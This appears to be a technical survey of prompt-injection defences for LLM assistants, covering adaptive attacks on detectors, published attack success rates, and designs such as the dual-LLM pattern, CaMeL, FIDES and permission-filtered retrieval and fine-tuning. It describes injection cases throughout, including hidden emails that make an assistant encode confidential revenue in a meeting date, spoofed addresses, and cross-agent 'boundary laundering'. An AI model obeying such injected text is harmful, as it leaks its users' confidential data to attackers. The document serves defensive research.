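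The results in the table are somewhat more favourable to spotlighting than Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt-based defences add no robustness. That conclusion fits the Gemini results, but the adaptive attack succeeded much less often on GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting than without it. Results varied a lot between runs, so a repeat might show a smaller difference. Nasr and colleagues also expect a larger attack budget to break GPT-5 Mini.

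StruQ failed in every case tested against an attacker model that learned from its successes and failures. The attacker only had to make the target print a chosen phrase, which is easier than getting an agent to find and send a file. Most of the successful attacks imitated a system prompt, and StruQ's training was supposed to prevent that kind of confusion.

Detectors also raise false alarms. A detector that reacts to suspicious words will also flag a harmless email about computer security. PIGuard's developers trained it to avoid this mistake and published NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing such words, according to *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026). Yet in AgentDojo, PIGuard cut the number of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed by almost half. It was the most resistant of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. Their adaptive attack beat the other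 three more than 90% of the time when Gemini was the underlying model.

Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office policy and presented the malicious action as a step the user's task required. A detector would have to know the company's real policies to recognise these as false. The ReLeak emails passed Microsoft's classifiers in much the same way, and a harmless-looking task was enough to get past LeakDojo's intent detector.

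Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defended agents for $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare people with the search program, which succeeded in 69% of them. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search program received the detectors' confidence scores. An outsider who emails Alice has none of this information, but he may be able to practice the attack if her company uses a commercial assistant that he can buy too.

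### Success rates in 2026

Newer models resist injection better than these results might suggest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average includes attempts by beginners, so it probably understates a skilled attacker's success rate.

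Anthropic publishes attack rates in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table combines figures from these reports, including tests of other companies' models, as the press and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) relayed them:

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
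| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
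| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

Gray Swan is a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, and IPI stands for indirect prompt injection. The Opus 4.5 figures, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show how much the number of attempts matters. If attempts were independent and each had a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

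1 − (1 − p)^k

The measured success rates were 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, a single-attempt rate of 4.7% would give 38% and 99%, so they are not independent. Attacks succeed quickly against some targets, while other targets withstand many attempts. The single-attempt rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate the risk of a long campaign.

The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which did poorly with a graphical interface, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time in a coding test that used Gray Swan's adaptive tool, VentureBeat later reported, but only 0.5% of the time on the IPI benchmark. The coding results don't show that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.6, because the attacks on Opus 4.8 may have been stronger.

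On the benchmark, single attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If real attacks worked equally often, an attacker who got one malicious email into the context of each of 1,000 employees' assistants could expect about two successes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, though that result seems to describe Anthropic's own software with its added safeguards rather than the model alone. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

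Anthropic chose which of these results to publish, and attackers will adapt to Opus 5 as they did to earlier models. Outside tests are becoming more regular. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers to hold its public competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also started a bug bounty that pays people to attack agents in software that companies use.

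### What perfect separation would leave open

A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would never carry out a request it found in its data, such as Bob's hidden request for Project X's revenue or the instructions in a poisoned support ticket.

But the model would still answer Bob when he types a question into the HR assistant, because it is supposed to follow the user's instructions. *SecPO* (2026), a recent training method against injection, explicitly assumes that the user is benign and excludes direct injection. A developer could add a higher-ranking rule that Bob must not see salaries, but the model would then have to judge whether each answer revealed a salary, and someone would have to revise the rule whenever Bob's permissions changed. Labelling Bob's messages as data wouldn't help either, because the assistant would then ignore his requests and be useless to him. Extraction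 through ordinary questions, as in IKEA, would also still work.

The separation score does not cover data that a model memorised during fine-tuning. It compares g(s, x + d) with g(s + x, d), so it depends only on how the model treats the text it receives. A memorised salary is stored in g itself, not in s or d, so a model that perfectly separates instructions from data can still reveal it.

It isn't always clear when a model has failed to separate instructions from data. If Alice tells her assistant to answer Bob's questions, she has authorised it to act on requests in his email, and the assistant has to decide how far that permission goes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as open research questions whether current definitions of separation are adequate and whether anyone can build a practical model that provably satisfies one.

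The same paper warns that untrusted data can also affect an agent's actions without containing any instructions, for example by supplying the details of a tool call. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send the quarterly accounts to the auditor, and the assistant looks up the auditor's address in her mailbox. An attacker has sent her a message that appears to come from the auditor and gives a new email address. The assistant treats the message as information and follows only Alice's instruction, but it uses the new address and so sends the accounts to the attacker.

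## Keeping untrusted text from steering data flows

The auditor's false address would fool even a model that never obeys text it finds in data. A developer can instead assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and use ordinary code to control which tools run and where their results may go.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant in two. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools. Between them sits a controller, which is ordinary software. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the design works like this:

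1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches it but doesn't show the privileged model the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model.
4. The controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

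The privileged model, which has the tools, handles the names of the variables but never their contents, so an instruction in the email can't reach it. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on to the privileged model.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. The quarantined model could also write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

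Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) identified another flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a colleague the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and the colleague's address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, so anyone who can edit the notes can have the document sent to a different address.

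### CaMeL: a fixed plan and labelled data

The DeepMind paper's own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, without seeing any untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. The paper calls these labels capabilities. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits its label, and the interpreter checks a policy before each tool call.

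Take the request for the colleague's document. Suppose Alice makes it, a contractor can edit the meeting notes, and the document belongs to the finance team, which has shared it with Alice and her colleague. The labels would develop like this:

| Step in the program | Who could have influenced the result | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the meeting notes | Alice, colleague, contractor | Alice, colleague, contractor |
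| Quarantined model extracts the document's name | Alice, colleague, contractor | Alice, colleague, contractor |
| Quarantined model extracts the address | Alice, colleague, contractor | Alice, colleague, contractor |
| Fetch the document | Alice, colleague, contractor, finance team | Alice, colleague |

The contractor appears in the last row because he could have changed the name, which determines the document chosen. He isn't listed as a reader, because a reader has to be on both the notes' list and the document's list.

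The final step sends the document to the extracted address. If the contractor has substituted his own address, the policy check fails, and the interpreter blocks the email or asks Alice. If he changes the document's name instead, the colleague may receive the wrong file, but only one the colleague is allowed to read. An instruction in the notes to search Alice's mailbox for passwords has no effect because the program contains no such step.

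In Willison's example of a simpler policy, the assistant can email addresses the user already trusts but must ask the user before emailing any other address.

The CaMeL paper says that the system does not fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and update its policies, and users who must approve many actions may start approving everything.

### Labels for trust and confidentiality in FIDES

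*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system. Its planner chooses each tool call after the previous one has returned, rather than writing the whole program in advance. Meanwhile, ordinary code tracks two labels on every message, argument and result. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists its permitted readers.

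Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. Combining two lists of readers leaves the people on both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

FIDES can then enforce two basic policies. An action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and its details are all trusted. Information may leave through a channel only if

R ⊆ S

where R is everyone who will receive it and S is everyone allowed to read it. The second policy doesn't stop an injected instruction from causing an email, but it limits what the email can disclose.

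Once the planner has read an untrusted email, its later decisions are untrusted too, and the first policy would block most useful actions. FIDES therefore uses Willison's variables to hide a result from the planner when showing it would change the conversation's labels. Everything else stays visible.

Some tasks depend on what the hidden text contains. If Alice asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create the event, the planner should create one only if the emails contain a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the plan. A second query then puts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. The label records that the first answer was only a yes or no, so a policy can allow that answer where it would reject free text.

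A prompt injection can still make the quarantined model do its own task badly. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model write an empty summary.

### Noninterference

Labels are a means of enforcing a property, and Goguen and Meseguer defined the strictest version of that property in 1982. They called it noninterference. For an LLM application, let D and D′ be two data stores that agree on everything a recipient r may read, and let O be everything the application lets r see. With the same request and the same attacker's text in both cases, noninterference requires that for every possible output o,

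P(O = o | D) = P(O = o | D′)

The definition compares probabilities because a model can give different answers to the same input.

Bob's attempt to learn Project X's revenue from a meeting date illustrates this condition. Two versions of Alice's mailbox might differ only in that figure, $7 million in one and $8 million in the other. Bob isn't allowed to see the figure, so the reply must suggest 7 May with the same probability in both versions. It may still suggest 7 May for an unrelated reason, such as a free afternoon in Alice's calendar. If Bob's hidden request works, the probability is close to 100% in the first version and close to zero in the second. Probabilities of 30% and 20% would also violate the condition, and Bob could exploit the difference by sending enough emails.

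Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for an agent because it would essentially forbid any action an outsider can observe after any step that might have read confidential data. FIDES instead guarantees a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows directly into a message but not what someone can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an assistant emails Bob only when a confidential file mentions redundancies, Bob can infer from receiving the email that the file mentions them, whatever the email contains. The guarantee doesn't cover timing or message length either.

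Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, came closer to the full condition. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved, with a machine-checked proof, that every program in it satisfies a version of noninterference with one exception, which is that secret data may affect whether the program finishes. If the program fails to finish with probability p under D and p′ under D′, then

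Σ |P(O = o | D) − P(O = o | D′)| ≤ p + p′

where the sum runs over all outputs. For failure rates of 1% and 3%, the differences add up to at most 4 percentage points. A program that always finishes satisfies the condition exactly.

Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL, which has no such proof. The first occurs when a program skips a branch. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, CaMeL leaves the variable labelled public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. The second occurs when a program fails and restarts. A secret can determine whether a policy blocks an attempt, and CaMeL doesn't track labels in the loop that restarts the program, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

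Neither leak lets an attacker write CaMeL's program, which still comes from the user's request. Either leak works only if that program already contains a suitable branch or retry, so an outsider would probably find both hard to exploit.

Both systems track only data that enters the context. Costa and colleagues assume the model is public, so a model fine-tuned on HR files could state a salary in an answer that carries no HR label.

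### Security and completed tasks

AgentDojo, the benchmark in which Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. Without any defence, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES with its policy checks switched off allowed 21, and with the checks on it allowed none, after the researchers excluded three cases that the benchmark had scored as successes. These are the shares of user tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

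| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings, and FIDES completed 50%. Hiding data in variables recovered only part of the task completion lost to the policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

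Some of the failures were intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. The labelling helped the security result. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

Tests of CaMeL by other teams found strong security and a heavy loss of usefulness. Garby and colleagues ran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each:

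| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% |

Randori, the paper's own agent, first practises its program on invented data, so that errors made while it corrects the program can't leak real secrets. It also lets the program declare some untrusted data acceptable before reading it. Without those exceptions, its score with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2%. The figures have margins of error of roughly 20 to 25 percentage points either way.

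In the same tests, CaMeL stopped all but 5 of 622 attacks without policies and all 588 with them. The policies prevented only a handful of attacks and nearly halved the number of completed tasks. They added little protection because AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to make the agent do something extra, such as send money to a stranger, and the fixed plan already prevents that. Stopping an attack that only changes the contents of a permitted email depends on the policies, and these results are little evidence of how well they would do that.

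*AgentSys* (2026), which presents another rival to CaMeL, reports that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL but that it completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. In tests on small models in *CapLite* (2026), 20 of 13,935 attacks got past CaMeL, which used 93,700 tokens per task, 3.3 times as many as an undefended agent. CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with 17,100 tokens per task and no successful attacks. CapLite's competitors that completed more tasks let hundreds of attacks through.

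*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 33 of 41 defences require extra computing, and 18 of those rely heavily on another LLM.

CaMeL's restrictions seem to hinder stronger models less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, with no policies switched on. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the plan lacked a step that the agent could recognize as necessary only after seeing a result.

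The same models also need CaMeL less, at least against familiar attacks. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, injections succeeded against undefended GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of 949 tests, against Fable 5 in 1.5% and against GPT-5.5 in none. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks might still beat GPT-5.5.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each with its own instance of CaMeL, and asked the group to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. A database record contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

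The agent that queried the database and the agent coordinating the work both treated the record as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated that request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the injected text and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that a hierarchy of two or more agents can't rule it out if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results to one another.

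The remedy is to give each agent two inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data that its privileged model can't access. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. Ordinary CaMeL had already cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, and this change cut it to zero.

Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If a plan emails one person when a report contains an error and another when it doesn't, whoever writes the report can choose who gets the email.

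### Rules for simpler applications

A company can apply the same idea without building an interpreter. A June 2025 paper, quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. It recommends limiting what an agent can do, and applies design patterns for doing this to ten example applications. One pattern is Willison's pair of models, and another fixes the list of actions before the agent reads anything untrusted.

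Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, is easier to apply. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that meets all three conditions should have a person supervising it. Willison (2025) writes in *New prompt injection papers* that the rule grew partly out of the lethal trifecta. The rule's third condition is broader than the trifecta's, because deleting a file counts even if no data leaves.

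An assistant that answers Alice's email has all three properties, so under this rule she would have to approve its replies. This approval step would stop an email to a stranger but not the suggestion of 7 May.

Developers who want stronger protection can use CaMeL, which Supabase suggests, or FIDES, for which Microsoft has published a tutorial. But all the success rates above come from benchmarks, so they don't show how either design would perform in a real company with untidy permissions.

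### Would CaMeL stop Bob's email?

Bhatt and colleagues say it would not, because the attack works without changing the plan and hidden encoding can defeat the policies. They support this with their example rather than an experiment.

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from changing the plan, but the text can still influence the data that the plan's steps process. When Alice asks for a reply to Bob, CaMeL might write a program that fetches his email, has the quarantined model turn it into a search query, searches her mailbox, and has the quarantined model draft a reply from the results. Hidden text in Bob's email can influence the query and then the draft. This attack would fail if the program read only Alice's calendar, but which sources it reads depends on the request and on how the privileged model interprets it.

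The point about encoding is true of only some policies. A policy that looks for financial figures would miss the date. One that only checks whether the address is trusted would let the reply through, since Alice asked to write to Bob.

A policy based on who may read each piece of data would block this attack. Suppose only Alice and Bob may read Bob's email, and only Alice and the finance team may read the message about revenue. Only Alice may then read a draft made from both, so the interpreter won't send it to Bob. Writing the revenue figure as a date makes no difference, because the draft's permitted readers depend on what the quarantined model read, not on what it wrote. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that CaMeL can enforce a nearly identical policy.

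The protection depends on correct labels and on checking at the right moment. If the revenue message has a default label that lets everyone read it, the check allows the reply. Costa and colleagues check policies before tool calls and treat text shown to the user as harmless, so the check would not run if the assistant only showed Alice a draft and she sent it from her ordinary mail program. To catch this, the application would have to count Bob as a recipient when it writes the draft.

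Asking Alice for permission would help only if the assistant told her that the draft drew on a message Bob isn't allowed to read.

Several exceptions can also leak more together than any one does alone. The survey *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) lists combinations of individually permitted flows among CaMeL's remaining weaknesses. For example, if a policy allows yes-or-no answers about confidential files, ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possible values. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies for being "temporally local" and adds rules about sequences of actions, which could limit the number of such answers.

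A policy based on readers also blocks harmless replies. If the search returns the revenue message but the draft doesn't use it, the draft still gets the same label as if it had. Costa and colleagues mention methods that estimate which messages influenced an answer and drop the other labels, but a wrong estimate could release a secret. Bhatt and colleagues would avoid the problem by checking Bob's permissions before the model reads the message.

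## Limiting the model to what every recipient may read

Checking Bob's permissions before the model reads Alice's mail is one case of a general rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose. Content may enter a model's training data, its retrieved context or its output only if everyone who will see the output is allowed to read that content. For retrieval, let R be the set of recipients, including the user, and A(d) the access control list of document d. The application may then use only

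D_R = every document d for which R ⊆ A(d)

Ordinary code makes this comparison before the model receives the text, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

### Why the model has nothing to reveal

A model's answer depends on the text in its context, its weights and the random choice of tokens. If the application leaves out the message with Project X's revenue, the model receives the same context whatever the figure is, so the probability of each possible reply doesn't depend on the figure. That meets the noninterference condition from the previous section. A disguised command or a secret code can change what the model does with its context, but the context doesn't contain the figure.

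This argument assumes that the model's weights do not contain the secret and that the forbidden documents do not affect which permitted documents the search returns.

When Alice asks for a reply to Bob, both are recipients, so the application leaves out the revenue message, which Bob may not read. The model still receives Bob's hidden request and may try to follow it, but it doesn't have the revenue message. If Alice's manager makes the same request and is on the revenue message's list, the assistant can answer it.

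If Bob copies Charlie into the email, the application checks Charlie's permissions too. For a shared report, it checks the permissions of everyone who can open it. When a useful document fails the check, Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant ask for Alice's explicit consent if she reviews its drafts, and leave the document out if it sends email by itself.

Unlike training a model to separate instructions from data, the rule also covers Bob's questions to the HR assistant. Bob is the only recipient, so the application searches only documents he may read. Any extraction attack he runs, including IKEA's ordinary questions, will collect only documents he could already open.

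### Filtering before or after the search

*VADER* (2026), a paper on filtered vector search, distinguishes three ways to apply such a check:

- Pre-filtering removes the forbidden chunks first, then compares the question with every chunk that remains.
- Post-filtering searches everything, then discards the forbidden chunks from the results.
- Inline filtering checks each chunk's permissions during the search.

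All three methods can keep forbidden text away from the model, as long as post-filtering finishes before the application builds the context. They differ in speed and in recall, the share of the closest permitted chunks that the search finds. Large stores normally use an approximate index, which links similar vectors so that a search can follow the links and examine only a small part of the store. Pre-filtering doesn't use these links, and in the tests in *Efficient Filtered-ANN via Learning-based Query Planning* (2026), it had perfect recall but was often 10 to 100 times slower than the other methods.

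Post-filtering keeps the shortcut but may return too little. Suppose Bob may read 5% of a store, spread evenly over all subjects. The ten chunks closest to his question will include, on average, half of one permitted chunk. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate how much wider the search must go with an inflation factor:

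λ = (all chunks in the index) / (chunks the user may read), rounded up

Here λ is 20, so the search needs about 200 candidates to find ten that Bob may read.

Forbidden documents tend to concentrate on certain subjects, so their average share of the store can understate the problem for some queries. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), an application that fetches α times as many chunks as it needs falls short when more than 1 − 1/α of them are forbidden. If it fetches 50 chunks to fill ten places, α is 5 and the limit is 80%. Bob might be allowed to read 95% of the store and still get nothing when he asks about salaries, because the 50 closest chunks all come from HR files he may not read.

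An empty result can also reveal that restricted documents exist. If Bob asks about a merger between two named companies and gets no results, although he knows of public documents that mention both, he can infer that the application removed other documents that matched his question more closely. This breaks the second assumption above, even though the model never received any forbidden text. Pre-filtering avoids the problem because it excludes forbidden chunks before the search ranks them, so they can't displace the public ones.

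Post-filtering works well when a user may read nearly everything. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) reports that in that case pgvector, PostgreSQL's vector-search extension, was about as fast as, or slightly faster than, FAISS when pgvector used post-filtering and FAISS used pre-filtering.

### Indexes built around permissions

A company can also build a separate index for each role, such as "HR" or "manager". Searches are then fast and complete, but the system has to store a shared document once for every role that may read it. In tests in *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), this took 27 times as much storage as a single index. Their own system copies only some of the documents, chosen to save the most search time within a storage limit. It answered queries up to six times faster than PostgreSQL's row-level security while using 1.4 times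 the storage.

Han and colleagues group documents that exactly the same roles may read into blocks, then copy or merge blocks within a storage limit. They report that in their own comparisons, EffVEDA, the quicker-to-build version of their system, answered queries 8 to 33 times faster than HoneyBee when each query came from a single role. They also found a single index with post-filtering more efficient for users who may read a large part of the store.

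Both systems are designed for one reader at a time. If that reader has two roles, the system combines the documents each role allows. The all-recipients rule instead requires the overlap between what different people may read. If Alice works in both sales and finance and Bob only in sales, her reply to him may draw only on what both of them can read. EffVEDA's original blocks should suit this rule, because every document in a block has the same readers and the application can skip whole blocks. Once blocks are merged, the application would have to check the documents again.

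### Choosing documents and users for fine-tuning

For a fine-tuned model, the rule has to cover the whole training set, so the company must decide which documents to train on and who may use the model.

Take a company with four employees and four documents:

| Document | Ana | Ben | Cy | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pricing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
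| Salaries | Yes | No | No | No |

Each "yes" is a link between a person and a document in a bipartite graph. A model is safe only if every user is linked to every document it was trained on, a pattern called a biclique. Ana, Ben and Cy have eight of the nine possible links to the handbook, sales plan and pricing. Cy has no link to pricing, so a model trained on all three documents could reveal the prices to Cy.

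The company has four sensible choices:

| People who may use the model | Documents it trains on | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cy, Dee | Handbook | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Ana, Ben, Cy | Handbook, sales plan | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Ana, Ben | Handbook, sales plan, pricing | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Ana | All four | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The two middle options tie on link count, so the company has to decide whether it would rather include Cy or the pricing document. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a later version give more weight to important users or documents.

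If an administrator names the users in advance, the program simply selects every document that all of them may read. Without such a list, it has to look for the biclique with the most links. That problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Take each distinct access control list as a possible group of users.
2. Collect every document that the whole group may read.
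3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Drop the result if it has too few users or too few documents.
5. Of the remaining results, choose the one with the highest number of users multiplied by documents.

In the example, the four lists produce the four rows of the second table. With a minimum of three users, the program would choose Ana, Ben and Cy. The third step never adds anyone, in this example or any other, because the collected documents always include the document whose list started the search.

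The shortcut can miss the best answer when no document's access list exactly matches the best group of users. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy can read one file, and Ana, Ben and Dee can read another. Starting from either list gives three users and one document, or three links. Grouping Ana and Ben with both files would give four links, but the program never tries that combination. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this should be uncommon in companies, where a few lists usually cover many documents.

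Microsoft offers an initial version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which large companies use to fine-tune models on their own data. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many users or documents the resulting models cover, so it isn't clear how much useful data remains after the restriction.

### A separate adapter for each group

A single model can't serve both Dee and Ana well. Low-rank adapters make it practical to train several versions, because the versions can share one base model. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trains one adapter for each group of documents with the same permissions. For each question, it picks the most relevant adapter that the user is cleared for.

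They tested this by giving a model the first half of a document and measuring its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. For Mistral 7B, it was 1.9 when the program could choose any adapter and 28.2 when it could not use the adapter trained on that document. The protection comes from leaving the adapter out, so it doesn't depend on the model refusing to use it. To delete a document, the company retrains only the affected adapter, which in these tests had less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model.

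Employees who belong to several groups are harder to serve. When Fleshman and colleagues combined the two most relevant adapters, Mistral's perplexity rose from 1.9 to 34.8. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Permissioned LLMs*, that averaging the effects of more than two adapters ruined the model's performance. Merging the adapters' weights worked better, but performance fell as they added more adapters.

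Jayaraman and colleagues got their best results by training a new adapter for every combination of groups that some user needs. Each adapter's users and documents form a biclique, meaning that every user may read every document. With n groups there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about a million for 20 groups, though they expect real companies to need far fewer. *Permit* (2026) still describes maintaining separate modules as a substantial burden as roles and permission levels multiply.

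For a reply to Bob, the application would load an adapter trained only on groups of documents that both he and Alice may read. The application must also identify them both correctly. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that selects an adapter using a key in the prompt, and notes that the system can't protect against a stolen key.

### Models trained to refuse by role

A company could instead train one model on everyone's permissions and tell it who is asking. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, tested this on two invented organisations with 20 roles each. The application puts the user's role in front of each question. Some of their models only decide whether to allow the request, while others write either an answer or a refusal. The table gives the range of average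 results across six models of each kind and two datasets:

| Method | Forbidden requests allowed | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | 18–77% | 4–7% |
| LLM that allows or denies | 20–34% | 2–12% |
| LLM that answers or refuses | 24–50% | 5–23% |

The most accurate model, one of the small classifiers, made the right decision 90% of the time but allowed 19% of forbidden requests. If Bob asked it ten questions that his role doesn't permit, he could expect about two answers without using any injection.

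Almheiri and colleagues also added text to prompts, such as a claim to be the chief executive. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters resisted these prompts 70% of the time on average, and 87% after training on similar ones. In one of the four test settings, however, resistance rose only from 69% to 70%.

Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes than these, which had at most 8 billion parameters. One of the datasets was also unusually hard because it assigned general-knowledge questions to roles more or less arbitrarily. For example, the chief executive may ask for the name of Amsterdam's largest station, but the HR manager may not. But error rates were mostly higher on the other dataset, which used realistic office questions. The results also varied widely between training runs and organisations.

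Even a much better model would only estimate permissions that the company's access control lists already record. Almheiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way to add or change roles after training, and that they didn't test it with retrieval or compare it with separate adapters. For confidential documents, leaving the data out is safer, but a role-aware model may still be useful for restrictions that document lists don't cover, such as which kinds of task an assistant should do for which staff.

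### When the recipient is outside the company

If Bob works elsewhere, he probably can't open any of the company's files. In that case, no model fine-tuned on internal documents is safe to use for the reply, and Bhatt and colleagues recommend using a general public model instead. The assistant might be able to retrieve only the earlier emails between Alice and Bob.

This restriction can block legitimate replies. To suggest a day for Alice to meet Bob, the assistant has to know when she is free, but Bob isn't allowed to read her calendar. People often write to each other to share information the recipient can't look up. A company could reduce the problem by publishing a limited version of some data, such as the hours when Alice is free without the names of her appointments, but it would have to do this separately for each kind of data.

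Alice can also consent, as Bhatt and colleagues suggest, but then the protection again depends on a person. Even if the assistant tells her that Bob can't read the revenue message, she may agree out of habit, or because she assumes the assistant needs it for background. Once she agrees, the model has the figure and can encode it in a date.

### Recipients the application doesn't know about

The application can check only the recipients it knows of. When Alice asks for a summary for herself, she is the only known recipient, so the assistant is allowed to read everything she can. If her mailbox contains an email like the one in EchoLeak, the model may send confidential data to the attacker's server. The application doesn't know that this server is a recipient, so the rule doesn't prevent the leak unless the application also closes or checks its exit channels.

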